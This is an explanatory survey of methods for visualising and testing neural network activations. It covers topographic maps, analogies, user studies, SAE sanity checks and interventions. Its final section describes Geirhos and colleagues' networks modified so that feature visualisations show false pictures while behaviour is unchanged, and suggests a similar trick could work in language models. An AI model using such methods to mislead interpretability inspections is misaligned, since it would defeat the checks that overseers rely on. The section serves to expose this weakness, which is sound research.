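Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp. Software often displays them as a coloured outline of the head seen from above, and estimates the colours between electrodes. Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, adapted this picture to a layer of a trained network:

1. Choose groups of inputs, such as the classes. Average each unit's activation within each group, then subtract the unit's average over all groups.
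2. Place the units on a plane so that units with similar values across the groups are close together.
3. Scale the positions to between 0 and 1 in both directions.
4. For each group, colour every unit by its value from step 1, from blue (negative) through white (zero) to red (positive). Fill in the space between units by blending their colours, which gives a picture of 100 by 100 pixels.

Every group has its own picture, but the units stay in the same places. White means that a unit's activation in that group is average for the unit, not that the unit is inactive, so a unit with an activation of 5 in every group is white in every picture.

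Krug and colleagues compared 11 ways of placing the units. Three were the projection methods PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. The fourth was a self-organising map, a small network that assigns similar units to nearby cells of a grid, and the fifth drew a graph that links the most similar 7.5% of pairs. The sixth, particle swarm optimisation (PSO), treats each unit as a particle. One force draws units with similar values together, and a second spreads the particles evenly:

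force = 1.5 / (r + 1)³ − 15e^(−r/2)

where r is the distance between two particles. A negative force pushes them apart, which happens up to a distance of about 24. Beyond that, a very weak pull closes gaps. The other five methods start from one of the first five layouts and apply only this second force.

Spacing the units evenly matters because of the blending in step 4. The t-SNE layout had gaps, and the blending filled them with the colour of the surrounding units. This enlarged the red region and wrongly suggested that most units were highly active.

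The first comparison used a network with 128 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. Krug and colleagues wanted round maps with continuous regions and no gaps, so they kept the six methods that use PSO. Over 100 repeated runs, they measured how smooth each map was, judged by how little it changed when blurred or when shrunk and re-enlarged. They also measured the number and size of its red and blue patches, preferring a few large ones. Starting from UMAP and then spreading the units gave the best results overall, both for this network and for a small convolutional one. PSO from random positions did about as badly on the first network as a baseline that ignored the activations.

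Roundness is an attribute of heads, so in Gentner's terms it should not count. The other measures give higher scores to smooth pictures with large patches. They don't measure how many of a unit's original neighbours are still next to it, or whether people draw correct conclusions from the map.

The examples of use are more persuasive. Krug and colleagues relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in a test set of clothing photographs as trousers. The map for images labelled "trousers" that the network seemed to misclassify looked very similar to the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which pointed to the false labels. In a second test, they relabelled 90% of the zeros in a digit training set as ones. The maps for correctly and wrongly classified zeros looked almost the same. But that pattern also appears when a network can't separate two classes, such as sneakers and ankle boots, so it doesn't identify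 the cause.

They also applied the method to VGG16, a large image classifier, using photographs of faces from seven racial categories. The maps for these categories were easier to tell apart than maps for seven random groups, which they take as a sign of racial bias in the activations. They add that a system built on VGG16 need not be biased. They chose an early layer, so average differences in colour or lighting between the categories' photographs could produce different maps.

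Another example showed the digit network over 1,875 training steps, using the layout from the final step throughout. Shapes emerged after about 20 steps and changed little after 500. This is partly a result of the method, because the layout groups units that are similar at the end of training. A layout based on the first step would tend to make the early maps look orderly and the later ones scattered.

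These data were all images. The method needs only group averages, which are easy to calculate for a table, but many tables have just two classes. In the loan network, the mean of h is 3.5 for refused applicants and 1.5 for approved ones, so step 1 gives +1 and −1. For g, it gives −1.5 and +1.5. With two groups, a unit's two values are always opposites, so one number describes the unit completely. The units therefore fall on a line, and the map's second dimension adds no information. An analyst would need more groups, such as several ranges of debt and income, to use both dimensions.

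### Training the layout into the network

An earlier speech-recognition version of the idea built the layout into the network during training. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, Krug and Stober (2019) arranged a layer's 256 filters in a 16 by 16 grid. (A filter is the small repeated calculation that produces a channel.) They added a term to the training loss that encouraged each filter's weights to resemble those of its neighbours, then averaged the activations for each phoneme, or speech sound.

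The values on the grid still didn't change smoothly, so Krug and Stober averaged them over blocks of 3 by 3 filters. This would make even a random grid look smoother. For each phoneme, they also constructed the inputs that most strongly activated its most active block, but these showed no pattern typical of the phoneme. The sound /T/ strongly activated many parts of the grid. They concluded that features were still spread over too many regions, and suggested constraining the activations instead of the weights.

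Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, built a layout into a transformer for text. In ordinary attention, each entry of a token's query vector multiplies only the matching entry of another token's key vector. The Topoformer arranges these entries on a square grid, and each key entry multiplies the sum of the query entries near it:

score = q M kᵀ / √d

where M contains a 1 for each pair of nearby positions and a 0 for all others. A second change restricts the layer after attention, so that each unit receives input only from units near its own position.

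The layout lowered test scores. A small transformer with one layer classified 83% of film reviews correctly without these changes, 81% with the first and 75% with both. Among larger models based on BERT, the usual design averaged 78.1 on GLUE, a set of language tests. A version with a single attention head per layer averaged 76.9, and the Topoformer, which also has one head per layer, averaged 75.3. The researchers consider this similar performance, although on one test of sentence similarity the Topoformer scored 75.1 and the single-head model 82.1.

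To interpret the layout, they used eight sets of 76 sentences, each set divided into two kinds of sentence. The maps had clear patches distinguishing living from non-living things, concrete from abstract meanings, and visual from motor meanings. Differences in grammar produced much weaker patches.

The colours on these maps show statistical significance, not activation. Suppose a unit averages 5.1 on 38 sentences about living things and 5.0 on 38 others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. The difference is only 2%, but the probability that chance would produce one at least this large is about 0.00004, so the unit would be clearly coloured. The real maps also colour small differences clearly. Binhuraib and colleagues found that the overall pattern of activation was very similar for both kinds of sentence, and say that the layout was "not easily interpreted".

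They also scanned the brains of five people who read 1,000 short sentences, and looked for patterns of variation shared by the brain and the model. The two strongest patterns generally matched. The grid made it possible to draw the model's side of the pattern as a picture, but the match didn't depend on it.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *TopoLM*. They trained a language model to predict the next token while rewarding spatial smoothness, and report clusters of units that correspond to meaningful groupings of text and closely match the brain's organisation. This is more direct evidence that the layout works as a model of the brain than that it works as a display, since a layout can resemble the brain's and still be hard to read.

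### When an area lights up

An algorithm chooses where units appear in a map drawn after training, whereas scientists discover where regions lie in a brain. Suppose six units have values of 3, 0, 3, 0, 3 and 0 for refused applicants. Drawn in this order, they make stripes. If an algorithm places similar units together, the order becomes 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, and half of the picture is red, although the network has not changed. A red region therefore shows that several units behave alike across the chosen groups, but not that the network has a separate part for refusals.

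The two kinds of layout support different conclusions:

| What a brain map may suggest | Layout added after training | Topoformer |
|---|---|---|
| The same place in two pictures means the same units | Yes, if both pictures use one layout | Yes |
| Neighbouring units respond alike | Usually, because the algorithm placed them together | Often, because training encouraged it |
| Neighbouring units share connections | Not necessarily | Yes, in the restricted parts |
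| The colour between two measured points stands for something real | No | Each unit has its own square, with nothing between |

EEG software estimates the real voltage on the scalp between electrodes. A topographic activation map fills the space between a network's units with blended colour, although there is nothing there to estimate. In a map with 128 units and 10,000 pixels, about 99% of the pixels are blended colour.

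The shared word "neuron" may add to the confusion. In an EEG map, each measured point is an electrode that picks up the combined activity of very many brain cells, whereas each point in an activation map is a single unit or channel. Gentner's overview lists this kind of situation as a known difficulty, because people find a mapping harder when similar things play different roles in it.

Comparing groups on one layout avoids most of these problems, and the examples with false labels relied on this kind of comparison. But the coloured matrix in ActiVis allows the same comparison without suggesting that the units have a location.

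### Maps and landscapes

Presenting a t-SNE or UMAP plot as a geographical map has similar risks. People expect long distances and large areas on a map to mean something, but in these plots they may not. The directions are also arbitrary, since turning the plot upside down doesn't change any relation between the points.

A landscape adds height, which can represent an activation. If debts and income are the two directions on the ground, the landscape for h is flat where h is zero and slopes upwards elsewhere. The analogy works well because the steepest way up is the direction gradient ascent would take.

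With thirty columns, a program has to project the applicants onto a plane and then fill in the heights between them. A point halfway between two peaks may not correspond to any possible applicant. A valley between the peaks may not be a barrier either, because thirty dimensions offer many more ways around it than two. The landscape looks equally solid with two columns or thirty, so a reader can't tell from it which conclusions are safe.

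### Do analogies help people?

There is very little evidence on these displays for text and tables. For text, researchers have trained layouts into models and interpreted those layouts themselves. None of the layout work described here covers tables. Krug and colleagues say their maps need no expert knowledge, though getting useful insight from them takes practice, and they report no test with readers. The closest experiments tested analogies described in words.

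In *Conceptual Bridges in Machine Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Cristescu (2025) studied 23 people with no machine learning experience. Twelve read formal definitions of four ideas about multilayer networks, and the other eleven read the same definitions with an analogy for each. GPT-4o had written the analogies, and 15 people with some training in machine learning, ten of them bachelor's students, had rated them. The raters agreed very little (reliability of 0.119, where 1 is perfect agreement).

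Participants answered one question on each idea before the explanation and one after it. These are the average gains:

| Idea | Analogy | Definition only | With analogy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | A hiker's stride | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Early stopping | Memorising practice exam answers | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Hidden layers | Relay teams on an assembly line | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
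| Bias | A thermostat's baseline setting | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Motivation didn't differ significantly either, although the analogy group scored higher on every part of the questionnaire. The largest gap was in confidence, 3.6 out of 5 against 3.0 (p = 0.21). Cristescu sees this as a possible benefit, but higher confidence without more knowledge could also be harmful.

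The study is too small to rule out a useful effect. With groups of 11 and 12, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The result for bias may be chance too, but the thermostat analogy is misleading, because a thermostat's setting is a target that the heating works towards, whereas a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its sum, like the −1 in h.

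A larger experiment also found no benefit from analogies. He, Balayn and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, had 280 people judge 14 photographs of skin lesions with advice from an AI system that was right on ten of them. To explain its advice, the system multiplied the network's internal activation for each medical concept, such as a type of streak, by the concept's weight in the prediction, and described the larger results as strong evidence. Some participants also saw an analogy, for example that a streak is a definite sign of cancer just as a beak is a definite sign of a bird.

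Afterwards, participants had to say which concepts pointed to cancer and which to a harmless lesion. On a scale from 0 to 1, those who were shown analogies scored 0.56, and those who saw them only on request scored 0.52. Those who saw the same sentences without analogies scored 0.58, and the differences were not significant. Analogies also didn't help people follow the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Only 39% of those offered analogies found them helpful.

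The beak analogy is sound by Gentner's standard because it preserves only a relation. But the sentence before it already states that relation, so the analogy adds nothing useful. A picture of a whole layer might do better because it could show many relations at once. Gentner's overview cites research in which pointing out the correspondences helped eight- and nine-year-olds understand day and night. The legend of a topographic map could similarly state that nearby units respond alike and that their position has no other meaning.

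## Testing whether a display informs its reader

People can like a display and learn little from it, so usability ratings such as those in the studies of animation are weak evidence that a display is informative. In a better test, people use the display to predict what the network will do, and an experimenter checks their predictions. Researchers can also test a display without participants, by drawing the same display for an untrained network or by changing an activation and measuring the effect.

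An imagined latent in a language model will serve as an example. Its feature page has the label "legal language" and these top examples, with the peak token in bold:

| Activation | Passage |
|---|---|
| 9.2 | The tenant **shall** indemnify the landlord |
| 8.8 | payable **pursuant** to clause 14 |
| 8.5 | The parties **hereby** agree as follows |

### Predicting which input activates a unit more

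To test a display, an experimenter shows it to someone, then asks which of two new inputs activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on channels of the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw either optimised images or real photographs as examples of what activates a channel, then chose between two new photographs.

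In the first experiment, with ten people, accuracy was 92% with real photographs, 82% with optimised images, and close to chance without any examples. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with real photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, included a version with only one example image, and accuracy was higher with real photographs there too, at 73% compared with 65%. Experts did no better than beginners. Channels chosen for their clear optimised images were not significantly easier than random ones.

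Real photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task because the new images are also photographs. A person can match them by features that usually appear together, without learning which feature excites the unit. Optimised images are supposed to isolate that feature.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

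With 50 people in each condition, accuracy was 60% with no examples, 67% with optimised images (68% in the paper's abstract), and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, which included real photographs and a mixture of photographs and optimised images. Optimised images were therefore no better than the alternatives at the task that should have suited them best. The 60% accuracy without examples means people could partly guess the answer from the photograph itself, and the examples added only about seven points.

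*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original task on 767 units from nine image networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants were about 80% accurate with real photographs, and did better with them than with optimised images in every network tested with both. Larger and newer networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

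Those trials used new photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers then used less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply with real photographs and almost to chance with optimised images, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do. People had mostly learned what the very top of the range looked like. Lists of top examples have the same weakness for text.

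None of these experiments used text. They are a good reason to compare any new display with real examples, but they don't show that optimised texts would do worse. An optimised text still consists of real tokens, and a reader may be able to pick out the one that matters. The people who rated ADAPT's texts judged how well each text fitted a known explanation, which is a different task. Automatic description scores do test predictions, but a language model makes them instead of a human reader.

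There may be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people use a display of a language model or a tabular network to predict its activations, though such studies are easy to miss. Some tools make an informal version possible. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, which shows a latent's example texts and how its activation relates to the classifier's predictions. Users can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the latent, and can test themselves by writing down a guess first.

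For the legal latent, the choice of texts determines how much the test reveals:

| First text | Activation | Second text | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lessee shall pay all costs | 8.1 | The soup needs more salt | 0 |
| I hereby declare this party open | 6.3 | My landlord can't evict me before June | 0.2 |
| The fee shall not exceed £50 | 4.9 | Shall we dance? | 0 |

Nearly everyone would get the first pair right. In the second pair, a reader who relied on the label would probably choose the text about eviction and be wrong. The latent seems to respond to the formal wording of contracts, even when the text describes a party, but not to legal matters in everyday language. The third pair suggests that the word "shall" alone is not enough to activate it.

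The test also needs a comparison group. Suppose people who see the whole page get 16 of 20 pairs right, and people who see only the label get 15. The coloured examples have then added almost nothing, even though 80% accuracy sounds good.

### Predicting the model's answer

A loan officer cares more about what the model will decide than about its activations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people could predict a model's answers on text and tables. They studied explanations of individual decisions, but one could test an activation display the same way.

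One network classified extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Between them they completed 39 sessions and gave 2,166 answers. Each session used one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum, and shows the words or columns with their weights.
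- Anchor finds a rule that nearly always leads to the same answer when it applies.
- Prototype shows a similar known case. It requires a network that classifies by similarity to such cases.
- Decision boundary shows a series of small changes that reverses the answer.
- The composite combines all four.

People did two tasks. In *forward simulation*, they studied 16 cases with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated their predictions. In *counterfactual simulation*, they saw a case, the model's answer and an altered version of the case. They predicted the model's answer to the altered version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that nobody could do well just by giving the true answer.

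Before the explanations, average accuracy was 62.7% for text and 70.7% for tables. These are the changes afterwards, in percentage points, with 95% margins:

| Explanation | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

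Only LIME on tables made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). An effect there is plausible because a weight for a column such as age may help with every new row, whereas a weight for the word "funny" helps only with reviews that contain it. But if no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value this low about 13% of the time. When Hase and Bansal combined the text and table results and analysed the two tasks separately, Prototype also improved counterfactual simulation, by 9.5 points (p = 0.032).

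Practice could account for part of any improvement that Hase and Bansal attribute to the explanations alone, because no group went through both rounds without explanations. The margins of error are also wide, so several of these methods could have a useful effect that the study was too small to detect.

The participants' ratings were a poor guide to how much an explanation helped them. They rated the composite among the best, although it didn't clearly help. A rating of 5 out of 7 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for text and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tables, and both ranges include zero.

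Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with a model. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, a 2024 paper, trains one model to predict another's answers and calculates

score = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

The subtraction is necessary because the second model may predict well from the input alone. But if a language model already predicts 95% of the answers without help, an explanation can add at most five percentage points, while a person who starts at 60% might gain much more. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can also bypass the explanations, in which case their accuracy is not evidence that a person would find the explanations useful.

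### Comparing with an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If its display looks as meaningful as a trained network's, the meaning must come from the data or the way the display works. For example, Rauber's handwritten digits already formed fairly neat clusters before training.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the running vectors of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The scores for trained and random models were often similar.

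Even in a random network, the token "hereby" starts with the same vector every time, and later layers preserve much of the difference between it and other tokens. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "hereby", and the description "the word 'hereby'" is correct. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

The latents themselves were different, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

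H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

where p_v is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token v in its top examples. Suppose the legal latent has 30% of its activation on "hereby", 30% on "pursuant", 20% on "thereof" and 20% on "shall". Its entropy is 1.37. A latent from a random network with 97% on "hereby" and 3% on "hereto" has an entropy of 0.13. Both could have a fuzzing score of 0.8, but only the first groups several words by how people use them. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in the random ones it generally stayed low.

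Other studies found a clearer difference between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could tell trained and random versions of their one-layer model apart by these scores. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their smallest model, which narrowed in larger ones. SAEs recovered much more structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are rare and match particular words, so some of the structure is present before training.

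A reader can't tell from a high average score what a model has learned. This holds even if a random network does perform a simple computation that the SAE describes correctly, a possibility Heap and colleagues raise. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing useful from trained models.

A related control keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions. One fixes the latents' directions at random values, another lets them move only slightly from those values, and the third fixes random values for the encoder weights that largely determine when each latent is active. The paper reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for these SAEs, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and a score of 0.69, compared with 0.72, for detecting concepts with a few latents.

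In the version with limited movement, training could still bring a direction much closer to a given target than a random direction would be. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can meet this condition and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any target at right angles to its starting value. A random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's running vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given target. In the version with completely fixed directions, the encoder could still learn when to activate each latent, which determines the top examples.

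Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data, where they knew the correct answer, is harder to dismiss. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at once and some active much more often than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered almost all of them, so the outcome depends heavily on the data and the method. The 20 or so active directions also overlap a lot in only 100 dimensions, which may make the task harder than it is in a real model.

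Constructed texts need the same control, because a search can also find a text that activates a unit in a random network. Cardoso and colleagues argue that constructed texts avoid the problem because they cause the activation instead of merely occurring with it. But in a random network, such a text would cause the activation without showing anything the network had learned.

### Changing the activation

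To test whether a model uses a latent, a researcher changes the latent's activation from f to some value v by altering the activation vector:

x_new = x + (v − f)d

where d is the latent's direction. The model then continues from the new vector. For the legal latent, one could measure the total probability that the model gives to words such as "hereby" and "pursuant" as the next token. The results might be:

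| Change | In a contract | In a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.1% |
| Latent set to 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Change of the same size in a random direction | 11% | 0.1% |
| Latent held at 9 | 19% | 6% |

The second row suggests that the latent contributes to legal wording. The third row is the control, because if the random change had also lowered the figure to 5%, the drop in the second row might only mean that any change of this size damages the model's predictions. The last row is the most striking, because it is hard to explain why a recipe would start to use "pursuant" unless the latent's direction promotes such words.

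A latent's top examples can also suggest a different meaning from its effect on the model's output. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that people interpret latents either from the inputs that activate them or by intervening along the decoder's directions. The encoder determines which texts appear as top examples, whereas an intervention uses only the latent's decoder direction. If the legal latent's examples were all contracts but raising it made the model write about cooking, the label "legal language" would describe when the latent is active but not what it does to the output.

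*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) applies a similar distinction to multiple-choice questions, where a latent that predicts the model's mistakes need not influence its answers. For example, a latent could be active on difficult questions only because they contain unusual words, and changing it might not affect the answers. The paper cites several studies as evidence that changing latents can sometimes change a model's behaviour, such as how it refuses requests.

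An intervention can also mislead, because later layers may make up for a missing latent, as they seemed to do for missing layers in tabular models. Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right set of directions. When Korznikov and colleagues tested how well latents worked for editing a model precisely, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. An edit can use several latents, so perhaps a combination of imperfect directions was good enough.

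The same test is easy to run on tabular data. For the loan applicant with h = 4 and g = 1, setting h to 0 lowers the score 0.5h − g from 1 to −1, so the bank now approves the loan.

### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. By modifying image classifiers, they showed that feature visualisation is unreliable in this sense.

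Their first trick added a small circuit to InceptionV1. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. A separate classifier, E, gives 1 for a real photograph and 0 for an image that the visualisation search has produced. This is easy to learn, because the search starts from noise and its images never look natural. The circuit then calculates, in effect,

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

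where k is a large number such as 100. For a photograph of a feather with F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1, the first part is 0 and the second is 8, so A responds to feathers. During the search, E = 0, the second part disappears, and A equals D. The optimised image of A therefore shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer and could swap the units' pictures or replace them with the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needed no classifier, added units that stay at zero on all ordinary images and become active only at the extreme activations that a search reaches. This gave all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, almost the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

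Few people would sabotage their own network, though a company might have a reason to do so before an inspection. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1, comparing the activations produced by a class's optimised image with those produced by real photographs of the class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third. The researchers conclude that optimised images don't explain how the network processes photographs, and recommend using the images to find ideas but not to confirm them.

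They also proved that, for many kinds of function, nobody can reliably predict the rest of a function from its highest and lowest points. The loan network's unit h = max(0, 2d − i − 1) belongs to one of these kinds. Compare it with

q = max(0, 10d − i − 41)

If applicants have at most five debts and can't have a negative income, units h and q both reach their maximum of 9 for an applicant with five debts and no income. Both are 0 for an applicant with no debts and no income. But for an applicant with four debts and no income, h is 7 and q is 0.

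Real examples would reveal what the feather unit responds to, since it still responds to feathers in photographs. But Geirhos and colleagues cite later work that manipulated real examples as well, so they are not a complete defence. Someone could probably build a similar trick into a language model, because ordinary text is easy to distinguish from the gibberish that many searches produce. Searches that keep their texts fluent would be harder to detect, which is a reason to keep them fluent apart from readability.
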